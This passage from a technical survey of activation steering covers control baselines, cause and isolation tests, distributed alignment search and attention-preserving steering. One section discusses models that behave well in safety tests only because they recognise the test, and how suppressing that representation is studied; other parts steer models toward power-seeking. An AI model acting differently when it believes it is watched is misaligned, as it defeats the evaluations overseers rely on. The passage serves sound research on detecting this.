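- shuffled vectors, made from the same examples but with the matching and opposing answers swapped at random in about half of the pairs, and then rescaled to the same length;
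- random directions scaled to cause the same KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

The third set is needed because two vectors of equal length can disrupt the model's output by very different amounts. Raj accepted a match within 10% and achieved this for 94.7% of these directions.

The CAA vectors raised the behaviour score by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. Out of 109 interventions, the CAA gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls in 105 when compared with random directions of equal length, in 92 when compared with controls with equal KL divergence, and in 79 when compared with shuffled vectors. With only 20 controls, that percentile depends almost entirely on the two highest values, so Raj treats these counts as descriptive.

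Shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, probably because some still point roughly in the original direction. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports that, for a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Random swaps cancel most of the shared direction but rarely all of it, and they cancel much of everything else too. Rescaling the short remainder to full length also enlarges what is left of the shared direction. This leftover part is as likely to point against the behaviour as towards it, so the average effect is near zero even though individual vectors can have large effects. A CAA vector that fails to beat every shuffled one may therefore still be specific to its behaviour.

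### Applying the procedure to clamps and learned interventions

Raj tested only CAA, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and cautions that other kinds of intervention may behave differently. Much of the procedure should still work for any intervention, because the budget, the paired confidence bounds, the frozen choice and the held-out test depend only on the model's answers. The steps that involve the strength need some changes.

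For a clamp, the developer tries different values of c. The change at a token is (c − z)d, so its relative size varies with the feature's current strength z. The natural counterpart of η is the average of ‖h' − h‖/‖h‖ over ordinary text, and the highest values are worth reporting too. Clamping at c = 0 removes the feature, so the candidates must also include the model without the clamp.

A learned intervention such as LoReFT has no multiplier of its own. A developer can multiply the whole trained change by a number s:

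h' = h + s Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

At strength s = 0 the model is unchanged, and at s = 1 the intervention runs as trained. Values between 0 and 1 are reasonable to try when looking for a setting that does less damage, although the intervention wasn't trained at them. The training examples have to be separate from both the selection questions and the held-out questions. If the intervention has a gate, its threshold also has to be chosen under the limit on lost capability.

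Some evidence suggests that trying a range of strengths is worthwhile for these methods too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including SAE features, LoReFT and other learned interventions, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Learned interventions tended to offer a better trade-off than vectors computed without training, but any activation method that had a larger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects.

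Yang and colleagues didn't set a limit on lost capability, and they chose each method's main strength setting on the same questions used to score it. They also averaged eleven kinds of side effect, each scaled to its own range. For the strongest learned method on the larger model, the average loss was 0.12. That could be a loss of 0.12 on every measure, or of 0.66 on two and nothing on the other nine. Raj's rule would distinguish these cases because it uses the worst benchmark instead of the average, and a developer adapting the rule to clamps or learned interventions should keep that part unchanged.

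## Checking that the control is causal and specific

An intervention can keep capability loss within the allowed limit and still control the wrong thing. A vector meant to stop a model from flattering its user might make it contradict whatever the user says, and MMLU wouldn't reveal this. A precise intervention has to be tested both for changing the intended variable and for leaving the others unchanged.

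### Change and isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built around these two tests. It uses facts that a model can correctly recall about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each city, the facts are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace of the residual stream that seems to carry a city's country. To test it, the researcher runs the model on a prompt about Paris and on a sentence about Tokyo, then copies Tokyo's values along the subspace into the Paris run, at the last token of the city's name. This is activation patching, h' = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh), with h from the Paris prompt and s from the Tokyo sentence. If the subspace carries the country and nothing else, the answers should be:

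- "Paris is in the country of": "Japan"
- "People in Paris speak": "French"
- "Paris is in the continent of": "Europe"

The cause score is the share of country prompts on which the model now gives the answer for Tokyo. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which it still gives the answer for Paris, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two.

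The mean of the cause and isolation scores can be misleading, so developers should look at both scores. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score near 0% and an isolation score near 100%, so it averages about 50%. In Llama 2 7B, the SAE features that Huang and colleagues selected for a city's language scored nearly the same, with 5.0% for cause and 91.8% for isolation.

It is also strange to require the third answer in the list. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that changes the continent along with the country may be drawing a sensible inference, but RAVEL counts this as a failure. A developer needs to decide before testing which consequences of a change are acceptable.

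The same two tests, change and isolation, apply to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues' refusal clamp did well on change but poorly on isolation, because it also made the model refuse many safe prompts.

### Training a subspace to fit a hypothesis

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the matrix R by training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The method works as follows:

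1. Write down the algorithm, including the intermediate variable to look for.
2. Take a base input and a source input. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if the variable had its value from the source input. Call this answer y*.
3. Run the model on both inputs and swap the subspace, using the formula above.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make y* more likely, with the model's weights frozen, and repeat over many pairs.

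The loss is

L = −Σ log p(y* | base input, with h replaced by h')

The developer still has to choose the layer, the token and the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that also learns the number of dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes "p and q" to illustrate why a rotation is needed. The inputs p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates them by 20° to get two hidden numbers, adds these and subtracts 1.8. It outputs "true" if the result is positive.

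| Input (p, q) | Hidden numbers | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

In one example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping the value of p should turn the base into "true and true", so the answer should become "true". If the researcher assumes that the first hidden number stores p and swaps only that, the hidden numbers become (0.60, 0.94). The result is −0.26 and the answer stays "false".

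The network stores p separately from q, but across two numbers, along the direction R = (0.94, 0.34). The base has a value of 0 along R and the source has a value of 1, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base. This gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true".

#### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers score such a match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer:

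IIA = (1/N) Σ [model's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the same swap]

The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model and in the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs. They should also report the score the model would get without any swap, since guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no task.

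Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, D) is true because neither does. They hypothesized that the network first decides whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of individual neurons. But these scores come from the examples used to train R, so they don't measure how well the subspace works on new inputs.

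A perfect score can also leave unclear what the subspace contains. In a second experiment, the language model BERT classified whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words, again with an IIA of 100%. But by training a second rotation inside that subspace, Geiger and colleagues could split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The subspace stored the words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. This may not matter for control, but it matters a great deal for understanding what the model represents.

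### How well the methods separate a city's country

RAVEL includes several ways of choosing the subspace. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A probe finds the directions from which a classifier can best read the attribute. A mask selects some of the activation's individual dimensions. Huang and colleagues also made versions of the mask and of DAS whose training loss has an extra term for isolation:

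L = L(country changes) + average over the other attributes of L(attribute stays the same)

The table gives the results for a city's country in Llama 2 7B, on cities left out of training. The last column is the mean of the other two.

| Method | Country changes | Other attributes stay | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.8% | 38.2% | 47.0% |
| Principal components | 58.6% | 36.3% | 47.5% |
| SAE features | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55.2% |
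| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| Mask | 70.6% | 44.8% | 57.7% |
| Mask with isolation loss | 73.0% | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| DAS with isolation loss | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |

Ordinary DAS was the best method at changing the country but the worst at leaving other attributes unchanged. Its loss doesn't penalise changes to the language or the time zone, so training can select any direction that helps to produce "Japan", even one that also changes those attributes. Adding the isolation term raised the isolation score from 30.1% to 82.7% but lowered the cause score by 18 points. LoReFT trains the same kind of low-dimensional edit, and its usual loss also lacks this penalty.

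Part of the remaining failure probably comes from the model. Country and language were hard to separate for all five methods trained with labels, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. If five different methods fail on the same pair, the model may not store the two attributes separately.

The location and size of the edit also affect isolation. With the isolation loss, DAS could change the country fairly well from layer 8, but the isolation score was only about 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 at layer 16. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation. A developer who chooses the layer and subspace size only by their effect on the target may therefore change too much else.

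#### Later results on newer models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, repeated part of RAVEL in 2025 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It measures IIA for a city's country, continent and language. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute that should change and half about one that should stay the same, so making no intervention scores about 50%. The table gives each method's IIA in its best layer.

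| Method | Gemma: country | Gemma: continent | Gemma: language | Llama: country | Llama: continent | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 67 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| Mask on dimensions | 65 | 71 | 58 | 59 | 80 | 64 |
| Mask on SAE features | 56 | 72 | 59 | 57 | 72 | 57 |
| Mask on principal components | 53 | 70 | 56 | 54 | 74 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 57 | 62 | 56 | 53 | 62 | 57 |

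DAS did best in every column, but its scores for the country are less impressive than they look. An intervention that left every unrelated answer intact and changed the country in only 34% of cases would also score 67%. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the RAVEL table because the models, prompts and attributes differ.

*MIB* used large public SAEs and trained the mask on labelled examples, but SAE features generally did no better than the activation's ordinary dimensions. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same Paris and Tokyo test to compare SAEs with each other. A clear label doesn't show that a feature controls only what it names, so a developer who clamps a feature labelled "France" should test whether this also changes the language.

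On multiple-choice questions, *MIB* also tested for a variable that holds the answer. Swapping the whole activation scored 100% in the best layer, as good as any method that chose a subspace. But that swap also replaces all the other information the token carries, so an intervention can get a high causal score without being specific if the test doesn't measure what else changed.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

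DAS selects whichever direction produces the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) objects that such a direction may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model stores a number x in an activation with three entries:

h = (x, x, 0)
output = h₂ + 2h₃

Later computation ignores the first entry and normally gets the answer from the second. The third entry is a dormant pathway, because it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

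Take a base with x = 1 and a source with x = 5, so the activations are (1, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 0). Now swap the direction R = (1, 0, 1)/√2, which skips the second entry altogether. The values along R are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds

(4/√2) × (1, 0, 1)/√2 = (2, 0, 2)

The new activation is (3, 1, 2), so the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as it would be if R stored x. But the second entry, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first entry, which has no effect on the output, and used it to change the third, which is normally zero.

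Breaking the direction into its parts exposes the problem:

| Entry swapped | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (5, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Third only | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First and third, along R | (3, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Second only | (1, 5, 0) | 5 |

The third entry is the only part of R that can affect the output, and swapping it alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, the effect also disappeared when they patched only the part of a subspace that could affect later computation. They consider this good reason to distrust the explanation.

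*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this conclusion. It argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also include explanations that researchers would find intuitive and desirable. It attributes the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

Both sides can accept the arithmetic above, but they disagree about what counts as a good explanation. A developer can still run the test on the readable part alone. The test is simplest inside an MLP, where a single output matrix determines which directions have any effect. In the residual stream, many later components read the same vector, so it is harder to show that a direction affects none of them.

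Using a dormant pathway may still be acceptable for control, since the output did become 5. But the activation (3, 1, 2) never occurs naturally, and Grant and colleagues showed that such off-distribution activations can have effects that appear only in another context. If another part of the model also uses the second entry, it will still compute as if x were 1. This intervention therefore needs wider testing than one that changes the entry the model normally uses.

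### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS restricts R to a rotation. Some variables may have no direction of their own, which is a reason to consider a more flexible map. In *MIB*, for instance, no method convincingly found the carried digit in two-digit addition, possibly because the models store it non-linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the test empty. They allow any invertible map φ in place of the rotation. The researcher applies φ to both activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and applies the inverse of φ to return to the model's activation space. The theorem states that, under five assumptions, some φ gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the task. The assumptions are:

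- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, so φ can act as a lookup table and store the value the algorithm needs in the numbers that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return an activation that produces the right answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map has then done the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

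The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. The hypothesised algorithm first identifies the order in which the names appear, then picks the name. With a non-linear map, the IIA reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

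With the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's ability. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues are cautious because the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

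#### What a researcher can still conclude

The best response to the theorem is to test whether the map generalises. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and their learned map got a low IIA when the test set contained different names from the training set. A lookup table for "Mary" and "John" has no entries for "Juana" and "Kristi". However, maps trained and tested on the same names did generalise to new sentences, so an ordinary random split is not a strong enough test.

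A copy of the network with random weights is another useful baseline. Geiger and colleagues ran ordinary DAS on random networks for the task with pairs of objects. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because DAS then had many random directions to search. If a method scores as well on an untrained copy as on the trained model, the score is not evidence of what the model learned.

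Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so.

A trained map can therefore control a model well but be poor evidence of how the model works. To trust the map as a controller, a developer needs high cause and isolation scores on new subjects and new wording, and little loss of performance on unrelated tasks. To claim that the model itself uses the variable, the developer also has to show that the map is simple, that it fails on a random network, and that the effect runs through activations the model normally uses. Similarly, the success of a learned intervention such as LoReFT on its target behaviour does not establish any of these last three conditions.

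### Separating a specific effect from general disturbance

Attributes such as a city's country have clear right answers, while for sycophancy or refusal developers can usually measure only a change in a score. They therefore need control directions, such as those Raj used, to rule out the possibility that the score changed only because the intervention disturbed the model in general.

#### Matching the disturbance

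Luo and colleagues, in *SteerCheck*, explain why control directions should match the real vector in KL divergence on unrelated prompts, not in length. For a small push of strength c along a direction v of length 1,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.2 for the steering vector and 0.05 for a random direction, the same push of c = 1 gives divergences of 0.1 and 0.025. The random direction looks harmless mainly because it received a weaker dose. At c = 2 its divergence is also 0.1, and the comparison becomes fair.

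Luo and colleagues adjusted every direction until its divergence, averaged over neutral prompts and 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the behaviour score. They then tested a CAA vector that steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy at layer 28. It shifted the difference between the two answers' logits by an average of 4.23 on 128 two-answer questions.

They compared it with 320 fully random directions, 320 random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary, and 320 shuffled vectors like Raj's.

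| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions that beat the CAA vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the CAA vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Mixture of main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about 26% of the CAA vector's. Apparently almost any disturbance of this size pushed the model somewhat away from the sycophantic answer. But in Raj's tests, the controls averaged close to zero. A developer can't assume either result in advance, so they should always report the control's effect beside the steering vector's.

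The CAA vector clearly beat the random directions and the mixtures, but against shuffled vectors it missed the strict significance level that Luo and colleagues had set beforehand. All four shuffled vectors that beat it had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so they were partial copies of the vector they were supposed to test. More data doesn't automatically solve this. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference, the typical size of the cosine is roughly

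A = √(mean of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

and the number of pairs cancels out. For this vector A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines along with any shuffled control. Both take only a line of algebra on stored activations.

#### How unique the direction is

Luo and colleagues also compared each control's effect with its cosine similarity to the CAA vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the full effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Many directions therefore work, so the CAA vector's success doesn't identify a single "sycophancy direction" in the model. This comparison pools all three kinds of control and covers one behaviour in one layer of one model.

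Reversing the vector gave an effect of −3.90. General damage is unlikely to produce nearly equal and opposite effects, so this is good evidence that the direction matters. The test requires only one extra vector.

An average can still hide failures on individual questions. On the seventh-worst of the 128 questions, the CAA vector moved the score by 1.5 in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues had also required the vector to beat the controls on this measure, and it didn't beat any of the three kinds. They say they don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so the failure doesn't prove that the vector lacks a specific effect. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which shows that the test can be passed.

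#### Less flattery or more contradiction

To tell whether a vector controls the intended behaviour or a closely related one, the developer needs prompts on which the two behaviours lead to different answers. Comparing the vector with random directions can't distinguish between them.

Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A model that has become more truthful should do better when the user is wrong and no worse when the user is right. A model that has only become contrary will also do better when the user is wrong, but it will do worse when the user is right.

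The experiment used two models and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, the result a paper about the vector would normally report. In three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right. The vector seemed to make the model oppose the user whether or not the user was right.

The results differed again for free-text answers, which three people rated. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of answers with the correct fact rose by 17 points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, it rose by less than 2 points when the user was wrong and did not rise when the user was right. Qwen3-14B had been the only model to pass on either automatic score, so a good result on one kind of answer is weak evidence of a good result on another.

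### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Anthropic examined this in system cards (its reports on new models) from 2025 and 2026 by suppressing internal representations of being tested. It compared the results with those of suppressing random or unrelated directions.

Comparing the intervention with random directions is essential because suppression could raise the rate of bad behaviour just by making the model worse at following instructions. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios, and in 8% when researchers suppress its representation of being tested. If random directions of matched strength raise the rate to 7%, most of the increase comes from general disruption to the model. If they leave it at 2%, the increase is probably specific to the suppressed representation.

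A separate check is still needed to show that the direction represents only whether a scenario is a test. It might also represent whether the scenario is fictional or a request is suspicious, and removing either could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Suppressing a direction for fiction in scenarios that don't look like tests would help to separate these effects.

An unchanged rate is reassuring only if the suppression reduced the model's awareness of the test. The developer has to confirm this first, for example by checking whether the model's outputs still mention being tested, because later layers may have restored the missing information or the model may represent the test in several places.

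## Tracing and repairing damage elsewhere in the model

When an intervention harms unrelated tasks, a developer can look for the mechanism and try to remove only the part of the change that causes the harm. This is easiest for steering that acts on attention, where a single term describes how the intervention changes what a head attends to.

### How steering moves attention to the wrong tokens

For each token, an attention head computes a query vector q. It compares q with a key vector kⱼ for every token it can read, which gives the scores

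sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in q. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the information it copies from the tokens.

Some methods steer the queries by replacing q with q + λr, where r is a steering vector and λ its multiplier. This adds λ r · kⱼ / √d to each score. Softmax gives the same weights if every score rises by the same amount, so only differences between tokens matter. For two tokens a and b,

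change in (s_a − s_b) = λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a price in the prompt and 20% to everything else, a ratio of 4 to 1. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 relative to all the other tokens, the ratio becomes 4/e ≈ 1.47 and the price's share falls to 60%. If steering lowers it by 2, the share falls to 35%.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) calls this attention rerouting. They steered the queries of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards power-seeking and gave it 100 GSM8K problems. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. In 11% of its answers, it wrongly claimed that information was missing, which the unsteered model never did. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, so these false claims can explain at most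 half of the loss.

### Removing only the harmful part of a vector

For each head, Luo and colleagues define the focus set as the fewest tokens that together receive at least 80% of the attention, and the tail as all the other tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, the focus set had fewer than 30 tokens. If M is the focus set's share of attention, steering doesn't change the ratio M/(1 − M) as long as it preserves the score gap between every focus token and every tail token.

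Making r perpendicular to all differences between keys would prevent the damage by leaving attention unchanged, but it would also remove the effect on behaviour, because query steering works only by changing attention. Even an approximate version, which removed from r only the directions that account for 20% of the variation in keys, eliminated most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA.

Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), blocks only the shifts from focus to tail:

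1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record the keys. The default set has 4,000 examples.
2. For each head, compute Σ = E[(k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ], where a is a focus token and b is a tail token. The expected squared change in their score gap is then (λ²/d) rᵀΣr.
3. Take the leading eigenvectors of Σ, enough to cover 90% of the sum of its eigenvalues, as the columns of U. Remove the components of r along them: r̃ = r − UUᵀr.
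4. Rank the heads by rᵀΣr / ‖r‖². Use r̃ in the top 20% and the original r in the others.

For example, let d = 4 and λ = 1, and suppose that a price and a filler word have keys that differ by (2, −2, 0, 0). A steering vector r = (0, 1, 3, 0) changes the gap between their attention scores by −2/2 = −1. Removing its component along (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 gives r̃ = (0.5, 0.5, 3, 0), which leaves the gap unchanged. The vector keeps 97% of its length and can still shift attention between tokens whose keys differ in the third coordinate.

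The next table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model rated power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The last three columns give accuracy, averaged over four steering targets.

| | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
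| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the behavioural effect of query steering and recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the GSM8K score was still 8.6 points lower than without steering. The comparison with CAA is less fair because Luo and colleagues added CAA's vectors at every layer, while the method normally uses a single layer. They also chose each method's strength based only on its effect on behaviour. A limit on capability loss would have led to weaker steering and less damage.

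A quarter of the calibration examples came from GSM8K, which was also a test benchmark, but calibrating on instruction-following examples alone worked almost as well. When the target was TruthfulQA, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 52.4% with instruction-following examples alone, 55.5% with the mixed set, and 26.6% without SKOP. Reading-comprehension examples alone gave 42.7%, so the choice of calibration data still matters.

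#### Evidence that the removed part does the damage

A shorter vector usually does less harm, so SKOP might have helped just by shortening r. To test this, Luo and colleagues steered only the 20% of heads with the highest risk and applied the two parts of the vector separately. They measured accuracy here as the mean of HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Vector applied | TruthfulQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
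| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 |

The kept part produced 88% of the gain on TruthfulQA but only 21% of the loss in accuracy. When the two parts had equal length, the removed part had a slightly smaller effect on TruthfulQA but did far more damage. It also took at least 10% of attention away from the focus set in 56.5% of cases, compared with 11.8% for the kept part. This is strong evidence that direction matters as well as strength.

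SKOP doesn't limit the behaviour to suitable requests. The model answered the pizza question correctly but added that precise transactions were a step towards "strategic influence and wealth". A developer who wants no power-seeking in arithmetic answers still needs a gate.

#### Long contexts

Luo and colleagues also asked the model to retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text while steering it to put its whole response in quotation marks.

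| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct retrieval:** no steering | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| with SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| **Response in quotation marks:** query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| with SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

Steering that seems harmless on a short prompt can therefore make the model miss a quarter of what it should find in a long one. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the same reduction in a token's relative score does more damage when many other tokens already share the attention. Lowering the score by 1 cuts a 99% share of attention to 97%, but an 80% share to 60%. SKOP reduced this loss without eliminating it, and the test covered only one model and one formatting instruction.

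#### Steering the residual stream

The derivation applies to queries, but a change to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and the MLP's input together, so there is no single term to remove. The effect of shifting the keys cancels if steering shifts every token's key by the same vector, because all the scores for a given query then change equally and attention stays the same. But CAA steers only the tokens after the prompt, so it shifts the keys in the answer and not those in the prompt. This can change how much the model attends to the prompt.

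SKOP itself requires no training. Calibration took less than five minutes on one GPU, and the same projections work for any query-steering vector in a given model, so developers who already steer queries have little reason not to try it.

### Changed activation length and rotation

Adding a vector also changes an activation's length. If an activation has length 20 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it with length 15, the new length is 25. The normalization before the next attention or MLP block divides by this length, so everything else in the activation reaches that block at 80% of its usual strength. The problem varies with depth because unsteered activations get longer from layer to layer, and *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) reports that this growth is exponential.

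They propose rotating the activation instead. Angular Steering chooses a plane with two perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂, and turns the part of the activation in that plane to a target angle θ. In the common formula h' = h + Rᵀ(t − Rh), the rows of R are b₁ and b₂, and

t = ‖Rh‖ (cos θ, sin θ)

Suppose the first two coordinates of h = (3, 4, 12) form the plane. The vector has length 13, and its part within the plane has length 5. Rotating that part to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), and rotating it to 180° gives (−5, 0, 12), both of which still have length 13. Adding 10 along the first direction instead gives (13, 4, 12), which has length 18.1, so after normalization the third coordinate is about 28% smaller than it would be without the addition.

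Rotation also limits the size of the edit, because the activation can move by at most twice the length of its projection onto the rotation plane. An activation with a very small projection therefore barely changes. However, the rotation sets the projection to a fixed angle and keeps only its length, so any other information the original angle carried is lost.

To control refusal, Vu and Nguyen compute the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at each layer. They use the direction most similar to those from other layers as b₁, and the main direction of variation among all the candidates as b₂. The adaptive version rotates only activations that have a positive component along b₁.

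#### How well rotation preserves capability

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version at 10° intervals on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on six small benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, mostly stayed close to normal. The main exception was Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which did worse at angles from 160° to 280°. Without the gate, the models with at least 7 billion parameters remained coherent at all angles, but both 3B models often wrote incoherent text. Llama 3.2 3B produced refusal phrases in several languages in reply to English prompts.

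These results don't rule out modest losses. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Benchmark questions are also harmless, so the gate probably left many of their activations unchanged.

Luo and colleagues independently tested the adaptive version on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It reduced the GSM8K score from 75.2% to 60.5%, while CAA reduced it to 14.0%. But it raised the TruthfulQA score only to 56.9, compared with 76.8 for CAA. On Gemma 9B, it reduced the GSM8K score from 79.0% to 58.2% and raised the TruthfulQA score by just 0.6 points. Rotation can therefore do substantial damage even though it doesn't change the activation's length, and part of its advantage over CAA may come from steering less strongly.

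### Directions that several behaviours share

Preserving attention and activation length doesn't help if the model uses the same direction for two behaviours. If v is a steering vector of length 1 for one behaviour and u is a direction of length 1 for another, adding αv moves the activation along u by

α (v · u)

With a cosine of 0.4, every 10 units of intended change bring 4 units along the other direction.

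*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) treats each behaviour as a small set of directions instead of one. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it found that refusal, jailbreaking and sycophancy share internal representations, and that changing one behaviour affects the others asymmetrically.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why removing one behaviour affects another more than the reverse. This can happen when the behaviours use different numbers of directions. Suppose behaviour A uses three perpendicular directions and behaviour B uses only one of them. Removing all three removes B completely, but removing B's direction leaves two of A's. A developer should therefore test how removing each behaviour affects the other.

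One option is to remove v's component along u, much as SKOP does with keys. This works if v has a useful part outside the shared direction. Otherwise, the projection also removes the intended effect.

### Damage to coherence and knowledge

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to personality traits and impersonations of famous people. Bas and Novak added average-difference vectors at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or 82.4 with prompting, depending on the model.

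These averages cover all trials, with multipliers from 1 to 20, and coherence approached zero at the high end. They may therefore reflect the damage from excessive multipliers more than the damage from a well-chosen one. They are still a useful warning, because the behaviour score peaked at low to moderate multipliers and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout.

The scores for the target behaviour differed greatly by category:

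| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

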